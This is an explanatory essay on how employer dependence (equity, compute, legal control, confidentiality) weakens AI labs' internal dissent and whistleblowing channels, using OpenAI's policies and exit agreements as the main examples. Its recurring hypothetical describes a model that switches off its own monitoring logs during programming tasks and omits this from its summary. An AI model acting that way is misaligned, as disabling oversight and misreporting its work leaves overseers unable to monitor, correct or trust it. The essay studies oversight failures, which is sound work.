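# How dependence on the employer can compromise internal dissent channels at AI labs

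## What internal dissent channels are and what they need from the company

An internal dissent channel is a way for workers to object to a decision or report a danger within their company. At artificial intelligence (AI) companies, these channels include arguments with a manager, anonymous hotlines, committees that review a model before release, and appeals to the board of directors. They matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because staff there often learn of a model's faults before anyone outside does. The company usually pays for, staffs and supplies the channels meant to check its decisions, and this dependence can weaken a warning even when nobody tries to suppress it. Much of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, partly because more of its disputes and documents have become public.

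### How a warning travels through a company

To see where a dissent channel depends on the company, suppose that six days before a new model launches, a safety researcher at a frontier developer is reading transcripts of it working on long programming tasks. In 3 of 40 transcripts, the model switched off the logging that lets engineers monitor it, finished the task, and left the change out of its summary. Before this can affect the launch, someone has to notice the fault, test it, report it, investigate it, escalate it and decide what to do.

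Employees need access to data and paid time to notice a problem. The researcher saw the transcripts because she had access to them and reading them was part of her job. If the company had restricted raw transcripts to the product team, perhaps for sound security reasons, fewer people could have spotted the problem. Moving her to another project a month earlier would have had the same effect, and without a warning, nobody could later accuse the company of burying one.

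Next she has to test what she saw. Three in forty is 7.5 percent, but with so small a sample, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 percent. Two thousand runs would narrow that to roughly one percentage point either way. Those runs need compute, the processor capacity used to train, run and study models, and in launch week the product teams want it too. If her request sits in a queue, she has only the small sample to show her manager, and he can truthfully say that the evidence is thin.

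Reporting puts her income at risk. Part of her pay is equity (shares or share-like rights), and much of it has not vested, meaning she has not yet earned it and would probably lose it if she left. She also needs permission to speak. Confidentiality rules may keep her from showing the transcripts to a colleague on another team. Publication review, which requires company approval before research or other writing is released outside the company, can delay a written account. A non-disparagement agreement can bar her from criticising the company, both while she works there and after she resigns.

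Then someone has to investigate, ideally a person who understands model training and whose bonus does not depend on the launch date. The company picks and pays that person. A lawyer who handles the complaint and must also defend the company against it has a conflict of interest. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* alleged such a conflict at OpenAI, whose channels then ran through its legal team. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the Compliance team oversees the review of reports. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, ranks the expanded policy as the most comprehensive among frontier companies.

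Money matters at this stage as well as independence, because the right to bring in an outside expert is less useful to an investigator who can't pay one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) relies on companies' own survey answers. All four companies that answered the question (OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) claimed that their whistleblowing function could open investigations and bring in outside experts without management's approval. But when the survey asked how these functions got access to technical expertise, only one company listed budget authority to hire outside AI experts without that approval.

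Even if the investigator agrees with the researcher, the finding still has to reach someone senior enough to act, and the company controls the route and the executive's calendar. Every manager along the way can shorten the account, so that "the model may disable its monitoring in up to a fifth of long tasks" reaches the top as "a known logging issue." The researcher has six days left, so even a week's delay would be too long. Deadlines would help, but two companies in the Future of Life Institute survey said they set no specific timelines for acknowledging or resolving reports.

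At the final stage, when somebody decides what to do, a dissent channel needs the authority to delay. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes giving that authority to junior technical staff. The 2025 proposal is for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas), so it isn't evidence of what companies do. Any staff member who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run at once, and a longer halt would need sign-off from progressively more senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that stopping a run is technically simple but getting permission takes time. She cites as precedent the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line may pull to stop it. She concedes that a saboteur could abuse this power, and offers a weaker version in which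 staff file a pause request that an internal team must review quickly. The researcher in the invented case has neither power, and the vice-president who promised the launch date will decide.

A warning can get through most of the six stages and still fail. If it had an 80 percent chance of passing each stage intact, and the chances were independent, only about 26 percent of warnings would get through all six (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). The 80 percent figure is illustrative, and independence is doubtful because one executive may control the compute, the investigator and the launch.

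### The main channels

Most objections never become formal reports. A researcher tells her manager that a test looks wrong, they argue about it, and somebody changes the test. OpenAI steers safety concerns towards such conversations first because, it says, evaluating them can be a "high context endeavor." That seems right but incomplete. The people involved already know the model, but they also tend to share a deadline and a boss, and they may write nothing down.

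An integrity line is a company hotline that accepts reports, usually with an anonymous option. Anonymity lowers the reporter's personal risk, but less than it might appear to. If a report includes details from transcripts that only four people had access to, the company can tell that one of those four wrote it. Leaving out the details avoids this but gives the investigator little to check.

A safety review body is a committee, officer or board group that assesses a model's risks and advises or decides on its development or release. Unlike a hotline operator, it can weigh technical evidence. Its effectiveness depends a good deal on whether it advises or decides, and on whether it hears from the researcher raising a concern or only from the team that wants to release the model. The board sits above it and can in principle overrule the chief executive, but directors mostly see what executives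 show them. A director who first learns of a technical dispute just before a launch has little to go on except management's summary.

Workers can also write a collective letter. Signing together makes it harder to single anyone out and shows management that the worry is widely shared, but a letter that many people will sign is usually less specific than one researcher's report. A worker can resign too, but resignation is a channel only to the extent that it changes a decision inside the company, and a worker who resigns loses access to the data that supported the objection.

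Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes two kinds of dissent channels in US government agencies. A reporting mechanism makes leaders aware of a dissenting opinion but places little obligation on them to respond. A resolution mechanism is a more involved process meant to settle the contested issue, and agencies generally use one when dissents are technical. A company hotline that sends an acknowledgment and then closes the file is a reporting mechanism, even if the company calls it something else.

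### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for these choices come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organisation getting worse can leave it (exit) or complain and try to repair it (voice). Both show that something is wrong, but voice also gives the reasons. The two often compete, because people who can leave easily have less reason to stay and argue. In Hirschman's example of a declining public school, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people best able to explain what went wrong. A safety team could lose its most worried researchers in the same way.

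Management may even welcome its critics' departure. Hirschman observed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their political enemies to go into exile, which kept them from protesting at home. A company that lets its critics leave on comfortable terms might likewise face less internal dissent, whether or not it intends to.

In Hirschman's account, loyalty makes people less likely to leave and more likely to speak up. But later writers on employment have pointed out that a manager may treat a complaint as disloyalty, which can keep loyal workers silent. Employees also have less power than a customer who complains to a shop, because they depend on their employer for a salary.

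Hirschman assumed that people generally give up nothing by leaving, except where loyalty is present, while voice typically takes "time, effort and perhaps even money," as he wrote in a later essay on exit and voice. For an AI researcher with unvested equity, exit is expensive too. Her employer also largely controls how hard it is for her to use voice, because it decides whether she may spend two days of working time and a few thousand model runs on her objection.

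### Capture, compromise and honest disagreement

Capture is a lasting state in which a channel meant to check management serves management's interests instead. Compromise is a failure of independence in one case, which may happen in a channel that normally works well. If the vice-president chose the investigator for the logging fault, that review was compromised. If vice-presidents have picked the investigators for years, and people have learned which findings are welcome, the channel is probably captured.

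Retaliation is an adverse act against a worker for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion or quiet removal from interesting projects. It often produces a chilling effect, in which other workers who have seen or expect retaliation stay silent. But a channel can be captured without any retaliation. Suppose a researcher reports a fault in a model. She keeps her job and her manager thanks her, but the model ships on schedule with the fault in it. She would have no grounds for a complaint under whistleblower protections, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report wrongdoing.

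Nor does losing the argument prove anything improper. The vice-president may know that a second monitoring system catches everything the first one misses. OpenAI asks employees who dislike an outcome to consider whether the decision had "good intent," sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. Those are reasonable things to ask, but a junior researcher usually cannot observe an executive's intent, and often was not in the room for the debate. Four other questions are easier to check:

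- Did someone free to disagree with management hear the concern?
- Did the decision-maker record a reason?
- Could the objector appeal?
- Would the result have differed if the company had guaranteed the missing resource?

The first three resemble features of the Differing Professional Opinions process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that oversees civilian reactors. As Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, a panel of three reviews a technical dissent. Its members ideally have expertise in the issue and come from outside the objector's chain of command. The objector can stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and can appeal the panel's final decision. She adds that fear of retaliation has often kept government employees from using their dissent channels, and that they have occasionally faced retaliation despite formal bans, so good procedure alone is not enough.

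A reviewer's freedom to disagree depends mostly on who sets their pay, promotion and next assignment. The recorded reason for a decision should address the evidence in terms that someone can test, such as "the backup monitor caught all three cases." "Leadership considered the issue" could be written about any concern. An appeal needs to reach someone who did not make the original decision, before the launch makes it pointless.

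The question about resources is the hardest because nobody can rerun the week with more compute, but it can be answered roughly. If the researcher runs her two thousand tests after launch, finds a rate of 15 percent, and the company promptly withdraws the model, the missing compute very likely changed the outcome. If the vice-president had written beforehand that he would ship even at 20 percent, and explained why, the shortage made no difference to the result, though his judgment might still be terrible.

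A bad answer in one case suggests compromise, but showing capture requires a pattern across many cases. A low success rate for objectors is not enough, because most of their objections might have been mistaken. Written reasons matter largely because, without them, an outsider cannot tell whether a channel that dismissed nineteen objections was right to do so.

### Why internal channels are still needed

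Workers should sometimes skip the company and go straight to a regulator or a journalist, but outsiders have much less access to the company's models. Bommasani and colleagues point out that independent evaluators need access to a model and the developer's permission to assess its risks, and that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, in effect threatening those who do it with bans or legal action. Unreleased models are even harder to examine. Some companies could narrow the gap with an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who has nearly the same access as an employee, but the assessor would still need the company's permission.

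The law also doesn't cover every risk. Releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may clearly pose a risk but, as Bommasani and colleagues note, break no existing law. A regulator who hears about it may have no grounds to act, but a manager can postpone the release.

People tend to raise problems internally first. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays for tips about financial misconduct, had first tried to deal with the problem within their organisation. There is no obvious reason to expect AI researchers to behave very differently, so a broken internal channel will waste the time of many who use it in good faith.

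Outside scrutiny is still necessary. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their technology, and that third parties are more numerous, diverse and independent than an internal team. The advantage of the internal channel is speed. If an engineer hears about the logging fault on the first of the six days, she may be able to restore the logging and retest the model before launch. A week after launch, the same repair could mean withdrawing a product that customers have built into their own systems. If the company has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run it), it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

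## Who receives and investigates a concern

Suppose the researcher who found the logging fault works at OpenAI, and her manager has dismissed her sample of 40 transcripts as too small. Under the 12 January 2026 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, the next step depends on how the company classifies her complaint. If it counts as misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. If it counts as an "AI Safety Concern," the company reviews how the decision about the model was made. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation."

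### OpenAI's two routes

At OpenAI, misconduct means a breach of law, regulation or company policy, such as fraud, harassment or retaliation. A worker can report it to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator establishes the facts and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.

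In the next step, which OpenAI calls "Align," the investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and reports to the "appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action." The reporter gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. For some kinds of cases, including retaliation, OpenAI may also check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

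Someone with authority over staff has to impose discipline, so involving a manager is normal. But OpenAI doesn't define which manager is "appropriate" or explain what happens when the manager and the investigator disagree. This hardly matters if the accused is a junior engineer, but if the accused is a vice-president, the appropriate manager may be the executive who gave him the launch date. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest when it assigns the investigator, but the policy contains no second check when the findings reach the manager.

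Safety concerns are handled differently. The researcher can escalate one to Compliance at any time, directly or through the Integrity Line. Compliance and subject-matter experts then review whether the right decision-makers have acted, or are acting, on "sufficient information." The experts could therefore agree with her that the model disables its logging and still close the file if the vice-president knew about the fault when he approved the launch.

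There is a case for limiting the review to process. Compliance officers rarely have the training to judge a model's behaviour, and OpenAI points out that people can disagree about safety in good faith. A reviewer who checks only the process won't overrule engineers on a subject she doesn't understand. But nobody on this route is clearly responsible for running the two thousand tests or finding out who knew what. The two-day acknowledgement, the conflict check and the 30-day update all belong to the misconduct route. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises timely consideration and notice that the review has ended, but it sets no deadline, which is a serious omission when the launch is six days away.

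The line between the two routes is also unclear. OpenAI classes *intentional* violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for assessing severe risks from its models, as an example of an AI safety concern. If a team skips a required test, the correct route may depend on whether it did so on purpose, which the person reporting it usually can't know. An investigator could find out by reading messages and interviewing the team, but only the misconduct route provides for an investigator. Compliance could move a case from one route to the other. Retaliation always counts as misconduct, so if a manager takes a researcher off her project for complaining, her removal falls under the investigation process, while the concern she raised may get only a review.

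Compliance and the experts also decide whether her concern goes higher. They may conclude that suitable people have already dealt with it, or they may escalate it to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (a company committee that assesses model risks) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. In misconduct cases, OpenAI "may" notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegation is. The policy gives the researcher no direct route to a director. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, which listed a board member or board committee among those to whom whistleblowers could report.

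### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative found

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) evaluated OpenAI's original three-page policy of October 2024 with help from employment lawyers and whistleblowing scholars. Its standards included the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive and the principles of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. AIWI identified seven priority problems. The main one was that the Legal team had a conflict of interest in running the process. Employees also couldn't tell what would trigger an independent investigation, and OpenAI had not committed to updating them on the progress of a case.

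AIWI sent these findings to OpenAI's leadership before publishing them, and the two sides discussed them. OpenAI replied that it had already started revising the policy. AIWI may have contributed to the improvements that followed, but the sequence of events doesn't establish that it did.

In its preliminary assessment of the 13-page 2026 version, AIWI judged that OpenAI had "significantly or partially" addressed 8 of 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI counts two of these three critical improvements, the central role for Compliance and the separate category for AI safety concerns, as partial. The third is the set of deadlines and follow-up checks, but AIWI does not mention that OpenAI attaches these to misconduct reports. An employee worried about a model therefore gains less than one would expect from the count.

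AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives, and in its announcement of the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) still lists Legal among the teams that handle reported violations. The policy offers no appeal, and OpenAI does not commit to publishing figures on the channel's use. Only the policy's EU appendix requires the company to get a reporter's consent before revealing their identity to anyone other than authorised staff.

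Employees may also be unable to enforce the policy. AIWI warns that an internal policy generally creates no legal rights unless the company explicitly grants them, and that American technology companies typically reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. It also found that OpenAI's policy omitted four requirements of California's frontier AI law (covered in a later section), including monthly updates to the person who reported the concern and a separate process for misconduct by senior leaders. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may meet these requirements in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report can judge only by the written policy.

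Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one AI company had responded with a cease-and-desist letter to the group's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### Channels at other developers

In December 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became the second major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy. The policy applies to suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models. Other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that the company had not published, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Employees can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, a company that supplies hotlines. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who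 was then Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about that officer's conduct go to Anthropic's president instead.

A researcher at Anthropic who raises a concern reaches someone senior who knows the subject, which OpenAI's policy doesn't guarantee. But the officer responsible for carrying out Anthropic's scaling policy also receives complaints that the company isn't following it. A researcher who thinks the officer misread a test result must decide whether to report a breach of the policy or the officer's conduct, and either report goes to a company executive. A board committee or an outside investigator would be further removed from the original decision, but would probably take longer to understand it.

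Few developers describe even a dedicated risk officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. The median score on having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without describing it. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit, which in many industries checks whether managers follow their own rules. The scores measure only written commitments, and a company may employ such people without mentioning them in its framework.

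The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the most recent comparison of reporting channels, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Meta was still developing a procedure for AI risks that would ultimately send reports to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A complaint about the pace of Meta's AI programme would therefore reach the executive who leads it. Google described its channels in a public code of conduct but had not published a full whistleblowing policy. Alibaba's code of ethics directed reports to a compliance officer. The institute found no public policy at Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai, though Mistral said it had a formal one. xAI hadn't published a policy either, but in the institute's earlier survey it had named its compliance or legal department as responsible for whistleblowing.

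### How the Future of Life Institute scores the policies

The institute rates each company on 29 items in five categories: reporting channels, protection of reporters, investigation, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI. It scores each item from 0 to 10 based on how well the company's published documents and survey answers match international standards. It gives a zero when it finds no information.

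| Company | Overall, Nov 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Investigation, Nov 2025 | Investigation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 2 | 6 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 1 | 2 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.5 | not rated | 0 |

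In the November 2025 scores, even the highest-scoring companies were weak on investigation. No company earned any points for acknowledging reports within seven days or for offering an appeal. OpenAI's score has since risen, largely because its new policy sets deadlines, which now earn it full marks on two items.

Because undisclosed items score zero, a company can raise its score by disclosing more without changing its practices. Anthropic's score for making its policy accessible rose from 0 to 10 after it published the policy. Meta's overall score more than doubled between the two editions, and over the same period it began answering the institute's survey. Some of that gain may be real, but at least some probably reflects what Meta told the institute, including plans for a procedure it hadn't finished.

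Differences of a few tenths between the leading companies' overall scores mean very little. The overall score appears to be the average of the five category averages, so each of the four items on AI counts twice as much as each of the eight items on channels. Some individual ratings are also puzzling. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, down from 10, though the company's policy describes a hotline that lets it communicate with reporters while they stay anonymous. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to 5.6, matching Google DeepMind's. The institute also gave OpenAI 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which AIWI could not find in the same policy.

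AIWI and the institute also do not provide fully independent checks on each other. AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies and used the institute's data in its own evaluation of OpenAI.

Four companies claimed investigative independence in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, and these claims need similar caution. OpenAI listed only one source of technical expertise, the authority to consult its own AI experts under confidentiality safeguards. Google DeepMind also listed AI experts within the whistleblowing function, and it was the only company with a budget for outside experts. In November 2025, the institute gave OpenAI and Google 5 points each for having independent, expert and well-resourced investigators, and gave Anthropic and xAI none.

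Google DeepMind also claimed in the survey that it acknowledges reports within 7 days and reaches an outcome within 90. The institute gave Google 0 points for the first commitment and 2 for the second. The institute may have doubted the claim or made a mistake. It admits in its 2026 edition that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### What company lawyers owe the person who reports

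Whichever channel the researcher uses, she may end up talking to a company lawyer. Formally, that lawyer represents OpenAI itself, not her or the vice-president, under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13, on which many states base their own rules. A lawyer who knows that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury must generally refer the matter to a higher authority in the company, if necessary the board. When the company's interests conflict with an employee's, the lawyer must explain to the employee that the company is the client.

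The duty to refer matters upward could help a researcher who has found fraud, but it is much less useful to one who has found a dangerous fault in a model that breaks no law. Even when complaints concern possible lawbreaking, the company lawyers who receive them "are not obligated to report those complaints to the government," according to the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes. The center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department.

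To support such warnings, AIWI says that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. This suggests that going to the company first offers little protection from retaliation. It doesn't mean that internal reporting carries a 95 percent risk of retaliation, since most people report internally first anyway, and an employer can't easily punish a worker for a confidential tip it never learns about.

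Attorney-client privilege can also hide the results of an investigation from the person who prompted it. The privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied it to an internal investigation in which Upjohn's general counsel had sent managers questionnaires about payments to foreign officials. The tax authorities wanted the answers, but the court sided with Upjohn, reasoning that companies need candid information from their staff to get sound legal advice. Without the privilege, a company might decide it was safer not to investigate.

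The attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, and its current management normally decides whether to waive it. An employee who tells a company lawyer everything she knows can't stop the company from passing her account to the government. She also can't make the company hand over its lawyers' notes. For this reason, company lawyers usually begin interviews with employees with an explanation known as an Upjohn warning.

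Harry Barko, a former employee of the military contractor KBR, accused the company of defrauding the US government and asked for the records of its internal investigation. Most of KBR's investigators were not lawyers, and federal rules required the company to have a compliance programme. In 2014, a federal appeals court nevertheless held in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* that attorney-client privilege could apply, because obtaining legal advice was one of the significant purposes of the investigation.

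The facts themselves are not privileged. The researcher could still testify about what she saw in the transcripts, and a court could order the company to produce them. But she might be unable to get the memo in which an investigator told the lawyers that she was right. If the company later dismissed her for poor judgment, that memo could be her best evidence. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out the company invoking the privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. The informality of OpenAI's safety review might help her, because a review meant to improve business decisions is harder to describe as legal advice, though a court would look at the purpose of each document.

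### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In early December 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, was testing image generators in his own time when he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3. OpenAI had built the model, and Microsoft used it in Copilot Designer. Jones says he reported the problem to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. In mid-December he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He says Microsoft's legal department demanded, through his manager, that he delete the letter. He did, and says the lawyers never gave him the explanation he had been told to expect.

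In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. By then he was also objecting to images Copilot Designer produced from fairly ordinary prompts, including sexualised images of women and pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. He wanted Microsoft to take the product down until it had better safeguards, or at least to add a warning and change the app's age rating. He told CNBC that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 feedback messages a day and that, according to colleagues, it had the resources to pursue only the worst problems.

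Both companies disputed Jones's original finding. Microsoft said it had investigated and confirmed that his techniques did not bypass the safety filters in its image products. OpenAI said it had investigated immediately and reached the same conclusion about its own systems. In March, Microsoft added that it had robust internal channels for investigating such problems and encouraged employees to use them. Soon after CNBC reported on Jones's letters, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had highlighted.

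The public record doesn't settle whether the December technique worked. Microsoft's changes in March suggest at least some of his later complaints had merit, and the company could act on them quickly once they were in the news. But Microsoft may already have been preparing the changes, so his internal reports may have had some effect.

The channel served Jones poorly, which could have happened even if everyone involved acted in good faith. Microsoft sold the product and OpenAI made the model, so each could reasonably treat part of the problem as the other's. OpenAI's current policy covers its own staff and others who provide services to it, which does not clearly include an engineer at a company that buys its models. When Jones went public, the department responsible for Microsoft's legal exposure contacted his manager. Jones might have accepted a written technical rebuttal, but by his account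 he was told to delete his letter without being given a reason.

### Testing whether hotlines work

Microsoft's assurance about its internal channels, like most such assurances, is hard to assess from outside. For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes tested such channels directly by contacting the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with inquiries about four kinds of alleged misconduct. At about a fifth of the companies, he encountered an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or a wrong email address. If the companies were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way.

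A company could have found these basic faults by calling its own number, but a reader of its written policies would have missed them. A company passes Soltes's test if someone answers and responds sensibly, even if its investigators always find in favour of management. His sample covered companies in general, so the one-in-five figure is not an estimate for AI developers.

A low number of reports is also poor evidence that a company has few problems. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than a million internal reports from roughly a thousand American public companies, using data from NAVEX, the same vendor that Anthropic uses. Companies whose employees reported more later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. In a 2018 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch wrote that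 an increase of one standard deviation in use of the system was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements over three years.

This correlation has more than one plausible explanation. Reports may let managers fix problems before anyone sues. Or well-run companies may both encourage reports and attract fewer lawsuits, in which case increasing the number of reports would achieve little. All the companies were also customers of one hotline vendor. The results are still evidence against the assumption that many reports indicate a badly behaved company.

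The number of reports is a poor measure of how many problems employees see. Ten reports could come from 20 problems if employees report half of what they see, or from 200 if they report one in twenty. An outsider would need to know how willing employees are to speak up to tell which is closer to the truth. Rough clues include the share of reports that are anonymous, how often investigators uphold reports, and how many employees who report problems later allege retaliation. An anonymous survey could measure more directly how many employees saw a problem and kept quiet.

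Some large companies that don't specialize in AI, including Siemens, Volkswagen and Microsoft, publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, but these figures can't show how a company handled any one complaint. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave all nine AI developers in its index a score of zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, and it has informally shared some information about the channel's use with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, according to AIWI.

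## Pay, equity and exit agreements

Some employees who see a problem keep quiet to protect their pay. At a frontier developer, much of that pay is equity, and until the company goes public, the company largely decides when employees can sell it. The researcher who found the logging fault could therefore have several million dollars in equity on paper and still need her next paycheck to cover the rent.

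### How equity works in a private company

A company grants a new employee shares, or options to buy shares later at a fixed price. These vest, or become hers, gradually, usually over four years. Many companies also impose a "cliff," an initial period in which nothing vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual terms, under which the first 25 percent vests after a year, so an employee who loses her job in the eleventh month gets none of the grant.

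An employee whose shares have vested still needs a buyer. Google's employees can sell theirs on the stock market, but staff at a private company generally have to wait for a tender offer, a sale the company organises. The company picks the date, decides who may take part and caps how much each person can sell. OpenAI had held three by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). The first was in mid-2021 and the second in spring 2023, so a worker whose shares vested just after the first waited almost two years to sell.

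### When a warning is worth the risk

Economists would describe the researcher's choice with a simple rule. She speaks up when the expected value of fixing the problem exceeds the expected cost of retaliation:

q × V > p × L

Here q is the chance that her warning fixes the problem, V is what fixing it is worth to her, p is the chance of retaliation, and L is what she would lose.

Suppose, for illustration, that an employee who raises a concern has a 5 percent chance of facing retaliation. If she would lose $2 million, the expected cost of speaking is $100,000. If she would lose $10 million, it is $500,000. With a 10 percent chance that her warning works, she would have to value fixing the problem at more than $1 million in the first case and $5 million in the second. A rise in the company's share price can therefore discourage her from speaking, even if nobody threatens her, because it increases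 the amount she could lose.

A poor channel has a similar effect. If an employee thinks the hotline has only a 1 percent chance of fixing the problem, she would need to value the fix at more than $10 million for reporting to be worthwhile, even with $2 million at stake.

The rule treats a 5 percent chance of losing $10 million as no worse than a certain loss of $500,000, which is unrealistic for someone with most of her wealth in one company. Suppose she has another $500,000 in savings and, as economists often assume, each doubling of her wealth improves her life by the same amount. She would pay about $190,000 to remove a 5 percent risk of losing $2 million, but nearly $1.5 million to remove the same risk of losing $10 million. Multiplying the sum at risk by five therefore makes speaking up more than seven times as costly to her.

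The rule also leaves out a lot. Someone who believes a model could kill people may think silence is wrong however much money she would lose by speaking up. Speaking up can damage her reputation with some employers and improve it with others. AI researchers are in demand, so she might find another well-paid job within weeks. That would reduce her loss, but a new grant of shares at today's price would not replace years of growth in the old one. She also has to guess the chance of retaliation from what happened to colleagues, so one well-known case of retaliation can silence people whom management never intended to threaten.

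### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused, or later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach, according to the report (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Vox published the documents five days later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that required departing employees to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that barred criticism, which gave the worker nothing in return except equity she had already earned.

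In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit paperwork expired after seven days. One departing employee asked for another week, and a company representative refused. Another asked for two weeks and was warned by email that not signing "could impact your equity." Most people signed. When one man declined and sought legal advice, OpenAI sent him new paperwork in which it threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers. Exclusion would have left him with almost no way to sell his shares, even if OpenAI cancelled none of them.

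The incorporation documents for the company that handled OpenAI's staff equity let management reduce a dismissed worker's vested equity to zero, choose who took part in share sales, and force former staff to sell their equity back at "fair market value." The forced sales worried people because they had declared the fair market value of their grants to be $0 for tax purposes. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or required a repurchase at $0.

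Some of these terms were more unusual than others. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual." Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over repurchases of their equity, and that OpenAI was far from alone in taking a tough line on resales. This suggests that workers at other private companies could face pressure over share sales even if their employers never take back vested shares.

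Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from his AI governance job at OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. *The New York Times* reported that he stood to lose about $1.7 million, the great majority of his net worth. He eventually kept the money. A simple comparison of expected gains and losses does not easily explain his choice, because he expected to lose the money and had no particular reason to think his criticism would change the company, but wanted to remain free to criticise it anyway.

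Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Vox's first report. He said that the company had never taken back vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Altman's signature was on the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, and OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about the apparent contradiction. Altman therefore had the chance to know about the terms, though he may not have read them.

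Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of and involvement in the practices, in a 2025 court declaration supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). The declaration is one person's account, and Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

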